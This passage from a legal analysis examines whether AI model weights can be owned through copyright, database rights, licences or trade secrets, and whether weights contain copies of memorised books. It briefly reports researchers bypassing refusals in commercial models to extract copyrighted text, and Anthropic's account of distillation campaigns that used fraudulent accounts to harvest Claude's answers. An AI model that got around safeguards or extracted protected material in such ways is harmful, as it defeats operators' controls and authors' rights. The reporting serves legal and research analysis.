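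A pending case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, bears more directly on the question of control. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney extensively to make a picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and he wants the court to overturn the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. In January, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) asked for judgment in the government's favour. The case was still undecided when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared in July. If Allen wins because repeated prompting gave him enough control, developers could argue that repeated training runs give them more control. If he loses, they can still argue that training a model differs from prompting one.

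A developer could also test whether its weights are copyrightable by trying to register them. American owners generally have to apply for registration before they can sue for infringement, so the Copyright Office would consider the question before a court did in any infringement suit over an American company's weights.

### Owning something and having a right to say it

Code can be protected by copyright but not by the First Amendment, or the reverse. The Third Circuit let Apple claim copyright in object code, but the same court's *Defense Distributed* ruling leaves purely functional code outside the First Amendment. A company could therefore sue a rival for copying its object code, but fail to show that the First Amendment applied if the government restricted that code.

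The First Amendment covers a newspaper's decision to print the height of a mountain. But under *Feist* the newspaper can't use copyright to stop a competitor from repeating the figure, because facts aren't copyrightable. A court could likewise deny copyright in weights without deciding whether publishing them is speech.

### The European database right and the British rule

European developers may also be able to rely on the EU's database right, which has existed since 1996 and is separate from copyright. It requires substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database, rather than creativity, so the money spent on training might count. Kluwer Copyright Blog argues that weights could qualify, but the argument faces two problems.

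A database must consist of independent materials that people can retrieve individually. The EU's Court of Justice requires that the materials keep their informative value when separated. It has applied this test generously, holding in *Verlag Esterbauer* (2015) that a topographical map could be a database. The blog infers that weights are independent enough if somebody finds value in them. This seems optimistic, because a single weight from a large network is informative to almost nobody, unlike a point on a map, which a cyclist can use to find a path.

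The investment must also go into collecting material that already exists. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the court refused to count resources spent on creating a database's contents. The blog suggests that weights represent information in the training data, or that they already existed because they are numbers. The second argument is too broad, since it would also treat the contents of a racing calendar as existing material because the dates existed before anybody scheduled races on them. The first is better because training does structure existing data, but a court would have to regard the weights as a presentation of that data and not as something new.

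Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has a rule that could help developers claim copyright in their weights. When a computer generates a literary or artistic work without a human author, the Act treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. An AI company that organises a training run plausibly fits that description. It would still have to show that its weights are an original literary work, and British courts now require originality to come from an author's own intellectual creation, an odd requirement for a work with no human author.

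The rule may not last. In December 2024 the British government consulted on whether to keep, clarify or abolish it, and leaned towards abolition unless respondents showed that it was useful. In September 2026 Chambers still described UK law as deeming someone to be the author of such works.

| | US copyright | EU database right | UK computer-generated works |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must show | Original human expression | Substantial investment in existing material | An original work and the arrangements for making it |
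| Who can claim | The author or employer | A maker based in the EU | Whoever made the arrangements |
| How long it lasts | For a company's work, usually 95 years from publication | 15 years, with a new term after substantial new investment | 50 years |
| Main obstacle for weights | Nobody chose the values | Training creates the values | Originality without a human author |

If the database right applied, a developer could control both copying of the file and fine-tuned versions that reuse a substantial part of it. American companies would not benefit, because only makers based in the EU can hold the right.

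### Open-weight licences without copyright

Many developers release weights under a licence that restricts their use. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses, such licences may limit commercial use, require attribution or forbid using the model to develop a competitor. Many also contain safety terms. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, forbids using the model to harass people or to spread false information in order to harm others.

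Suppose Ann downloads a model from its developer and clicks to accept a licence that forbids redistribution. She uploads the file to a public site, and Bob downloads it without seeing any terms. If the developer owns copyright in the weights, Bob needs its permission to copy the file, even if he has never heard of the licence. If there is no copyright, the licence is only a contract, so the developer can sue Ann for breaking it but has no contract claim against Bob, who never agreed to it.

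Even if a developer held copyright in its weights, it could not enforce every safety term against Bob through an infringement claim. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that players who used bots in an online game broke the game's terms but did not infringe copyright, because using a bot violated none of the owner's exclusive rights. Breaking a ban on medical advice might also not be infringement, since giving advice is not copying.

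Ann's promise may be unenforceable too. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that came with a CD-ROM of telephone listings, although under *Feist* nobody could hold copyright in the listings themselves. The court reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. Many courts follow *ProCD*, but Henderson and Lemley find that others, particularly in the Second and Sixth Circuits, have become more willing to reject contract claims that recreate copyright protection.

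A term banning redistribution would do the most to keep a developer's other safety terms attached to the file, but it is also the most likely to fail because it most resembles copyright. A term banning use of the model to build a weapon resembles copyright less and has a better chance of being enforced, but only against people who agreed to it.

### The LLaMA leak and safety terms

Model weights can quickly spread beyond the people who agreed to their licence, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA language model. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers who requested access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained that the model had become available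 worldwide "without monitoring or oversight" (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Hawley's office, 2023).

Meta could sue whoever had broken the licence, if it could identify that person. But thousands of later downloaders had never accepted the licence, so Meta turned to copyright. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) told GitHub that it owned LLaMA and asked the site to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, including the project and its copies.

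That response does not show that Meta owned anything. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website can avoid liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material after a proper notice. The site therefore has good reason to comply without investigating the claim, and no judge reviews the claim first. A user can send a counter-notice, after which the copyright owner normally has to sue to keep the material offline. Henderson and Lemley write that Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people began to contest its notices.

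Legal threats can still work against people who prefer not to fight. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post from May 2026, reports that a free-software project removed all its modified Llama models after a company representing Meta contacted it. The project also announced a mirror of its software in Germany.

Safety terms have a weaker enforcement record. Meta cited Llama 2's ban on certain high-risk uses when the government asked about the dangers of open models. By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term, even though people openly used image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue websites over such pictures, but relied on a public law and did not need to prove that anyone had accepted a licence.

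Some developers have stopped relying on custom licences. In September 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Willison (2026) welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses, so a developer that chooses it loses little if weights turn out not to be protected by copyright.

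Legislators sometimes require particular licence terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI systems to put hidden labels in what they generate, and developers must include a licence term requiring licensees to preserve that ability. A developer that learns of a violation must revoke the licence within 96 hours. If weights have no copyright, revocation alone may do little to stop someone who already has the file. The Act is stronger because it separately orders the licensee to stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley favour this approach of directly forbidding the harmful use by statute. The hypothetical ban on publishing dangerous weights works the same way, and would bind Bob as well as Ann.

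## Do weights contain copies of the works they were trained on?

A developer may own no copyright in its weights, but the file could still contain other people's copyrighted work. Language models train on many books, songs and articles, and some can reproduce long passages from them. If the law treats such weights as a copy of a novel, anyone who copies the file also copies the novel. The novelist could then sue a person who downloaded the model, even if that person never agreed to the developer's licence.

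### How weights can hold a passage

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the text so far. After "The dog barked at the", "cat" may be more likely than "moon" because of patterns across many sentences in the training data. But training can also make one specific sentence far more likely than any alternative.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* gives an example from a test of Meta's Llama 3 using "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence the linguist Noam Chomsky made up to show that a sentence can be grammatical without making sense. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each later word more than 90%. The model's chance of producing the whole sentence from its first word is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in seven. "Furiously" has a high probability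 after "sleep" because Chomsky's sentence was in the training data, not because English grammar makes the word likely there.

Engineers say a model has memorised a training text when its weights encode the text so strongly that the model can reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to output that text. Researchers rely on extraction because they generally cannot identify which weights hold a passage. The computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that if a model outputs a passage that was not in the prompt, the passage must have come from the weights, because the model has no "magical portal" through which to fetch text from elsewhere.

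That inference needs care, because a model can also produce text by following a general rule. The toy unit reproduces all four rows of its training table, but anyone who knows the rule for AND could do the same. A long passage from a novel is different, since no rule of English generates it.

Adi Haviv and colleagues object that extraction depends too much on prompts to prove that anything is in the weights. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate system supplies much of the image. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) replies that extraction involves no separate system, because the model itself generates the text. This reply is convincing when the prompt is short and the output is long. It does not help when extraction fails, because researchers may just not have found the right method yet.

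### One chance in a thousand

A model usually selects each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model reproduces a certain passage with a probability of 0.1% each time. The chance of missing it in *n* independent samples is 0.999ⁿ. To have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, a user needs:

1 − 0.999ⁿ = 0.9

n = ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,300

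| Samples | Chance of seeing the passage at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,300 | 90% |
| 4,600 | 99% |

It seems odd to say that a file contains a passage if a user might need thousands of attempts to extract it. Anyone who wanted to read the passage would buy the book or borrow it from a library instead.

But 0.1% is a very high probability for a specific passage of 50 tokens (about 38 words). When researchers tested models on books published after training, the probabilities of reproducing such passages ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶. Even at the top of that range, it would take about 23 quadrillion samples to have a 90% chance of producing the passage. Identifying one output among a thousand takes about ten yes-or-no questions, compared with about 53 for a passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Most of the information needed to identify the memorised passage is therefore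 already in the weights.

The number of attempts needed to extract a passage also depends on software outside the weights. A passage with a probability of 0.1% may still be more likely than any other continuation, and a program that searches for the most likely text will return it every time. Lemley and Cooper note that such programs can often recover these passages almost word for word on the first attempt. Extracting a passage from the same weights may therefore take thousands of attempts with one program and only one with another, which complicates any legal test that counts attempts.

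### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements of memorisation in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. Earlier studies had mostly estimated the average share of training data that a model memorised, which is of little use to a court deciding whether someone copied a particular plaintiff's book.

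The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, taking a 100-token sample at each step, which produced about 27,000 overlapping samples for *The Great Gatsby*. For each sample, they calculated the probability that the model would follow the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token.

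Most of the models did not memorise most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. Starting from a few words of the first chapter, the researchers used the model to generate nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book. The output was 99.2% similar to the original on a simple measure, and many of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. Two older Meta models of similar size had not memorised these books to the same extent.

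Lemley and Cooper tried the same procedure on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that Meta had also used for training. Llama 3.1 70B produced a plausible story with some of Kadrey's characters, but no passage that closely reproduced his text.

These results count equally against the claim that weights hold only general statistics and the claim that a model is a copy of everything in its training data. They also make class actions harder, because an author whose book a model memorised has a different case from one whose book left no recoverable trace. Finding out which authors are in which group takes a lot of computation. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of GPU time to test about 0.1% of Books3, itself a small part of Llama's training data.

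### Books in commercial services

Companies that sell access to a model add filters and train it to refuse certain requests, so results from open weights might not apply to commercial models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word and appeared in the right order.

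The best runs for the first *Harry Potter* book gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The table's results can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a check, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and extracted nothing.

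The researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its 4% figure measures what OpenAI's service let through, and its weights may hold much more of the book. A court could treat GPT-4.1 leniently if it considers what users can get from the service, but the refusal would be of little help in deciding what the weights contain.

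All four models date from 2025, and the companies have since released newer ones, but the experiments still show that refusals and filters do not remove a book from the weights.

### The Copyright Office's reasoning

The U.S. Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its Part 3 report on 9 May 2025. Most of it concerns the use of copyrighted works for training, but a few pages address whether the resulting weights are also copies of those works. AI companies had told the Office that weights are not copies. Google wrote that no copy of the training data is present in a model, and OpenAI described weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships.

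Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out that the image generator Stable Diffusion takes up 4 gigabytes, while its training images took up around 80,000 gigabytes. No method of compression could fit all those images into the model. This is a good argument against the claim that a model contains everything it was trained on, but the model could still contain copies of a few thousand images.

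The U.S. Copyright Office reasoned as follows:

1. If a model can generate a close copy of a training example that was not in the prompt, the example must exist in some form in the weights. Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", one image generator produced a nearly identical version of a portrait from its training data.
2. Weights are "fixed", as the Copyright Act requires of a copy, because the numbers do not change unless someone trains the model further.
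3. People do not have to be able to perceive the work directly. The Act covers works that people can perceive "with the aid of a machine or device", and a JPEG file likewise stores a picture as numbers that describe waves.
4. Copying the weights therefore involves copying the memorised work. It infringes only if the weights retain a substantial amount of the author's protected expression, and if no defence such as fair use applies.

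The third step is hard to dispute. Copyright law has long treated a film on a disk as a copy of the film, even though nobody can watch it without a player. The difficulty of reading weights matters less here than in Rozenshtein's argument about speech, because for copyright it is enough that a machine can recover the work.

The second step is weaker. The numbers are fixed, but this does not prove that every text they can produce is fixed too. The Office also did not say how likely the model must be to produce a text, so it is unclear whether its reasoning covers the passage with a probability of 0.1%.

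OpenAI's description of weights as numbers is also hard to reconcile with some of the free-speech arguments for open models. CDT, for example, called weights "uniquely" expressive. A developer could try to reconcile the two by saying that weights express patterns in language as a whole but no individual author's words. The second claim is untrue for at least one author, because Llama 3.1 70B reproduced *Harry Potter*.

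The report's status is uncertain, and even a final version would not bind a court. The Trump administration dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, around the time the report appeared. HHR Art Law (2025) reported that no final version had come out by July 2025, and Lemley and Cooper were still citing the pre-publication text in the summer of 2026.

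### Kadrey and Andersen

Judges in two early California lawsuits seem to have reached opposite answers. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, writers claimed that the Llama models were themselves infringing derivative works, meaning works based on their books. In November 2023 the judge called this claim "nonsensical" and dismissed it. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists made a similar claim about Stable Diffusion. The judge dismissed it in 2023 but allowed claims about the model to proceed in 2024, after the artists amended their complaint.

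The difference lay mostly in what the plaintiffs had alleged. The writers in *Kadrey* had not claimed that Llama could output copies of their books, while the artists in *Andersen* had alleged that their works remained inside Stable Diffusion in some form. The *Andersen* judge distinguished the cases on that basis, and the U.S. Copyright Office agreed with him.

Both decisions came before trial, when a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to infringement. *Andersen* therefore does not establish that Stable Diffusion contains anyone's pictures. The case matters for open models because the claim against one defendant went forward even though that company had only downloaded and used a model that others had trained.

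Meta later won a ruling in *Kadrey* that its training was fair use, partly because the writers had too little evidence that it harmed the market for their books. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* and in a similar lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, did not show that they could extract substantial parts of their books. No American court has yet decided whether a model's weights are a copy based on evidence of extraction.

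### Munich and London

European courts ruled on the question first, and they reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, in its lawsuit against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced copyrighted song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that those answers infringed copyright and that the lyrics memorised in the model were also infringing copies.

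The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the American music generator Suno. The songs at issue included "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the British journalists' union magazine The Freelance, reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which people still regard as a copy even though it discards some detail. The judges also heard about academic research on extraction and found that memorisation in the model was an act of copying in Germany, separate from the training in the United States.

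In London, the picture agency Getty Images lost most of its copyright case against Stability AI on 4 November 2025. During the trial, Getty had dropped its main claim, which was about training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. That left a claim of secondary infringement. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the rules on this are aimed at people who deal in infringing goods that somebody else has made. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

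Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this. Her judgment states, in a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and that any single image has only a limited effect on them. This would be a poor argument for a general rule, because a JPEG does not directly store pixel values either. It is more reasonable as a finding about the evidence in the case, because most of the billions of training images probably left no recoverable copy.

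The courts in *Suno* and *Getty* were considering different evidence, though they differ in tone and *The Freelance* says that the *Suno* ruling directly contradicts *Getty*. GEMA could show lyrics coming out of ChatGPT. Getty claimed that an "infringing copy" need never have contained an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*), so its argument did not depend on finding its pictures in the weights. A judge could accept that a model which recites a song contains the song and still find that Getty had not proved its case.

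Neither dispute is over. *GEMA v. OpenAI* was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote in January 2026, and Lemley and Cooper still described it as under appeal that summer. In the High Court case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025 because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. According to a summary on Mondaq, she wanted her order to make clear that she had not ruled on the abandoned training claim.

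The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The case tracker in Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending.

If Getty wins, British law could reach further than the Munich rulings. A model that memorised nothing might still be an infringing copy because of how its developer trained it, and a company that imported it into Britain could be liable.

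An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion concerns the model's outputs, so the court could follow it without deciding whether the weights contain the articles.

### Lemley and Cooper's functional test

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to ask how easily someone can extract a work from a model. Under their test, a model contains a copy of a work if and only if a person can extract it "with relatively little effort". Lemley has represented the defendants in *Kadrey*, *Andersen* and *Bartz*, though he had no clients when the article appeared. The test is not especially favourable to those defendants, since it would make Llama 3.1 70B a copy of *Harry Potter*.

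They first argue that the wording of the Copyright Act cannot settle the matter. Under the Act, people infringe by making copies, a copy is an object in which a work is fixed, and a work is fixed when someone embodies it "by or under the authority of the author". On a literal reading, no unauthorised copy could infringe. Courts sensibly ignore that reading, but this means they cannot simply apply the definition to a new technology.

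Lemley and Cooper therefore compare models with more familiar cases. Microsoft Word contains every letter in *Hamlet*, but a user would have to type the play to get it out, so nobody thinks Word contains *Hamlet*. The game *No Man's Sky* generates planets as the player arrives. Its code is fixed in the copyright sense, but a planet that no player has visited probably isn't. At the other extreme, a compressed music file contains a song because playing the file reproduces the song the same way every time.

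*Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B resembles the music file, since a few words are enough to produce the book repeatedly. They see no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, at least with current extraction methods. Other works fall between these two and appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If only one output in 1,000 matches the book, they argue, it would be strange to say that the other 999 were already stored in the model, and so strange to say it of the match. They conclude that such a model holds ingredients and not a copy.

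They concede a difficulty with this argument. The matching passage might have a probability of one in a thousand, while every other output has a probability of one in a hundred million. The match then stands out from the model's other possible outputs, whereas an unvisited planet in a game does not stand out from the other planets. The ingredients comparison understates how much of the passage training has already put together.

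They criticize the Copyright Office on the same grounds, saying it declared, "without case support", that anything contained in fixed weights is itself a fixed copy. They are right that no case law supports this and that fixed numbers do not by themselves make a fixed work. But they overstate the Office's position, which limited infringement to weights that retain substantial protected expression. They and the Office would both treat *Harry Potter* as copied in the weights and *Sandman Slim* as absent, and they disagree mainly about works that are hard to extract.

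A problem with the functional test, which Lemley and Cooper acknowledge, is that as extraction methods improve, a model could contain no copy of a book this year and one next year without any change to its weights. A developer publishing the weights could not know which books a court would later find in them. Lemley and Cooper would prefer the legal test to be whether a model generates infringing output, regardless of any copies inside it. They doubt that current law allows this, and they worry that asking Congress to revise the definition of a copy might make matters worse.

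### What this means for publishing weights

If weights contain a copy of a novel, copying the weights is infringement unless a defence applies, even if nobody asks the model for the novel. A company that keeps its weights private makes relatively few copies, all on its own machines, while an open-weight developer invites the public to make more. Those copies could multiply quickly. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that users had downloaded one small version of Llama 3, though not the one that memorised *Harry Potter*, more than six million times in a month.

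Each person who downloads the file makes a new copy, so the novelist could sue Bob as well as the developer. The developer may have no copyright that would let it stop Bob from sharing the file, but the novelist, who had nothing to do with the model, might be able to stop them both. The novelist could also seek damages and ask the court to order the model destroyed.

Lemley and Cooper think it makes little sense for open models to carry more legal risk merely because of how developers distribute them. However, a company that discovers its hosted model reproducing a novel can quickly add a filter, while a developer that has published the weights cannot add one to copies already held by other people, who can run the model without any filter.

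The same difference affects the defence that the copying was trivial. Courts excuse trivial copying, such as when a picture appears for a moment in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this defence to memorised works that users cannot practically extract. This would help a company with effective filters much more than it would help an open-weight developer. They also cite research showing that arguments about trivial copying usually fail.

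Fair use is the more important defence in the United States. It permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. Trial judges in *Kadrey* and *Bartz* held that training language models was fair use. Another judge rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where the defendant had used legal summaries to build a competing research service.

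The argument for fair use carries over fairly well to a memorised book that the model never outputs, since the book only affects how the model writes other things. It carries over less well to a published file from which anyone can recover the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore say that the analysis would differ for models that developers share with others. The Supreme Court has also recently given more weight to whether a use is commercial, and a model is more obviously a commercial product than the dataset it was trained on.

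The Copyright Office added a broader theory of market harm, under which a large number of competing AI-generated works could count against fair use even if none of them copied the plaintiff's book. Lemley and Cooper reject this theory as contrary to existing cases. If courts accepted the theory, a developer could lose the fair use defence even for a book that users would never extract from the model.

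A defence that succeeds in a US court may not help abroad. According to The Freelance, the Munich judges in *Suno* wrote 30 pages on American fair use because the training had taken place in the United States, but they still ruled against the company. They found that it had bypassed download restrictions to take the songs from YouTube.

Copyright could therefore block some open releases, but which ones would not depend on how safe the models were. A harmless model that recites a popular novel might be too legally risky to publish, while authors would have no claim against a dangerous model trained only on licensed chemistry papers.

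## Weights as trade secrets

An AI company that keeps its weights on its own servers can treat them as a trade secret, and may not need copyright in them. Trade secret law doesn't require an author or originality, so it doesn't matter that a program calculated the numbers.

In the United States, owners can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and prosecutors can bring charges under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Both use the definition in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), which covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, including formulas, programs and codes. Weights fit that description easily. The owner must then show:

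- **Secrecy.** Other people who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it by proper means.
- **Value.** The information has actual or potential economic value because of that secrecy.
- **Reasonable measures.** The owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

To win a lawsuit, the owner must also prove misappropriation. This usually means the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it knowing it came from a thief or from someone who owed a duty of secrecy. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage.

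The EU's definition has the same three parts. LESI's *The Trade Secrets Directive* (2024) explains that information can be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". That wording suits weights, because the secret lies in where a number such as 0.013 sits in the network, not in the number itself. Britain uses the same definition, and China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has similar requirements.

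### Closed, shared, leaked and released weights

| Where the weights are | Are they secret? | What counts as reasonable measures | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Yes | Limits on access, monitoring, confidentiality agreements | A hacker, or an employee who takes the file |
| With a cloud host or auditor | Yes, if the recipient must keep them confidential | A contract and technical limits on copying | A recipient who discloses or misuses them |
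| Leaked online | Perhaps, for a short time | Good security before the leak and a fast response after it | The leaker, and people with reason to know of the leak |
| Openly released | No | None are possible | Nobody |

Closed weights are the easiest to treat as trade secrets because keeping them secret has commercial value. A rival that obtained them could offer the same service without paying for the training. That value shrinks as other companies publish models of similar ability, and keeping an old model's weights secret may eventually be worth little.

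The security measures do not have to be perfect. Programmers at Goldman Sachs signed confidentiality agreements, could not email source code to themselves, and could see it from home only through a remote connection to their office computers. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Aleynikov* (2018), the bank also blocked most websites where they might upload code but overlooked one in Germany. A programmer, Sergey Aleynikov, used that site to take the bank's trading code, but a federal trial judge still treated the code as a trade secret.

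Trade-secret law therefore gives developers a reason to invest in security, but not necessarily to invest enough. A company could take every step a court considers reasonable and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service.

A developer can share weights with a cloud host or an auditor without losing trade secret protection, as long as the recipient has a duty to keep them secret. Sending them to an auditor without a confidentiality agreement would be risky. The agreement does not have to stop the auditor from reporting how the model behaves, since any customer can observe much of that behaviour.

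The main advantage of trade-secret law over a contract is that it can apply to people who never agreed to the developer's licence. Someone who uses leaked weights could be liable for misappropriation if they had reason to know the file was stolen. The same can apply to someone who finds weights that a developer posted by accident, unless they materially change position before learning of the mistake, perhaps by building a product on the weights.

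This advantage lasts only while the weights are secret. *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court case, concerned a program for decrypting DVDs like the one in *Corley*. The state's supreme court had already held that an order against publishing a trade secret need not violate the First Amendment. But the appeals court overturned the order against Andrew Bunner because the industry had not shown that any secret remained after the program had spread so widely.

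Information stops being secret once it is generally known, even if it is not readily available by proper means. To protect leaked weights, a developer would therefore need to show more than that downloading a stolen file is not a "proper" way to get it. Nobody knows trillions of numbers in the ordinary sense, even inside the company that trained them, but a court would be unlikely to call a file secret when every competitor had a copy. The developer could still seek damages from the leaker for destroying the secret.

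A developer that openly releases a model's weights ends their trade secret status and cannot restore it by withdrawing the download. The developer can still keep secret anything it has not published, such as the training data, the training code or a stronger version of the model.

### Independent creation and reverse engineering

Trade-secret law gives a developer no claim against a rival that trains a model from scratch, even if the two models perform identically. The US definition of "improper means" excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) likewise permits independent discovery and the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product. A patent holder, by contrast, can enforce the patent against someone who made the same invention independently.

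Reverse engineering means examining a finished product to learn how it works. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook, describes it as uniformly accepted, even when the maker used trade secrets to build the product. If a model runs on a phone or in a car, a buyer who takes the device apart and reads out the weights has a good argument that this was lawful reverse engineering, though a contract or another law might still forbid it. A model on a company's server is much safer, because customers receive only its answers.

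Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, information an employee has memorised can be a trade secret if it meets the usual definition. Nobody could memorise the weights of a large model, but an engineer might remember which mixture of training data worked best. A court would have to separate that secret from the engineer's general skill, which she can use in her next job.

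### Distillation without access to the weights

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to give it similar abilities. The toy unit shows why this is awkward for trade-secret law. Someone who can only send it inputs could try all four pairs, record the outputs and train a new unit on them, with both weights and the bias starting at zero. The perceptron rule would produce weights of 1 and 0.5 and a bias of −1, while the original has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5. The new unit does the same job, but its maker has never had the original numbers and could not work them out from the outputs.

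Nobody can try every input to a large model, so a distiller collects many answers on the subjects that matter most. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. According to Anthropic, they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Their main targets included coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

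When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the developers used resellers that spread requests across large networks of accounts. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but Anthropic identified the campaigns by patterns such as thousands of similar requests arriving from coordinated accounts.

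Anthropic could make a good case that these methods were improper, since opening accounts under false pretences is a form of misrepresentation. The developers might answer that they were only reverse engineering a product. The US definition of improper means does exclude "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means", but the word "other" suggests that reverse engineering must itself be lawful. A court could decide that the exclusion doesn't cover reverse engineering done through fraud.

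The secret the developers acquired is harder to identify, because they got the model's answers rather than its weights. Anthropic sells those answers to the public, and customers may show them to anyone. A term forbidding customers from training a competing model does not help much, because it does not require them to keep the answers secret.

The best precedent for Anthropic may be *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). Compulife let the public look up life insurance quotes online, and a competitor used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Southeast, held that the whole database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and that taking so many could be improper.

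But the quotes in *Compulife* came from an existing database, so anyone who collected enough of them had reproduced part of it. Claude generates its answers on request, and 16 million of them do not reproduce any part of the weights file. Anthropic would have to persuade a court that its secret was the model's overall pattern of behaviour, which is close to claiming ownership of an ability.

Anthropic would have a stronger claim to any reasoning that it hides from customers. The company reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The resulting text could be a trade secret in its own right if it revealed something Anthropic had kept hidden, but it would be ordinary output if Claude had just made up a plausible explanation on request.

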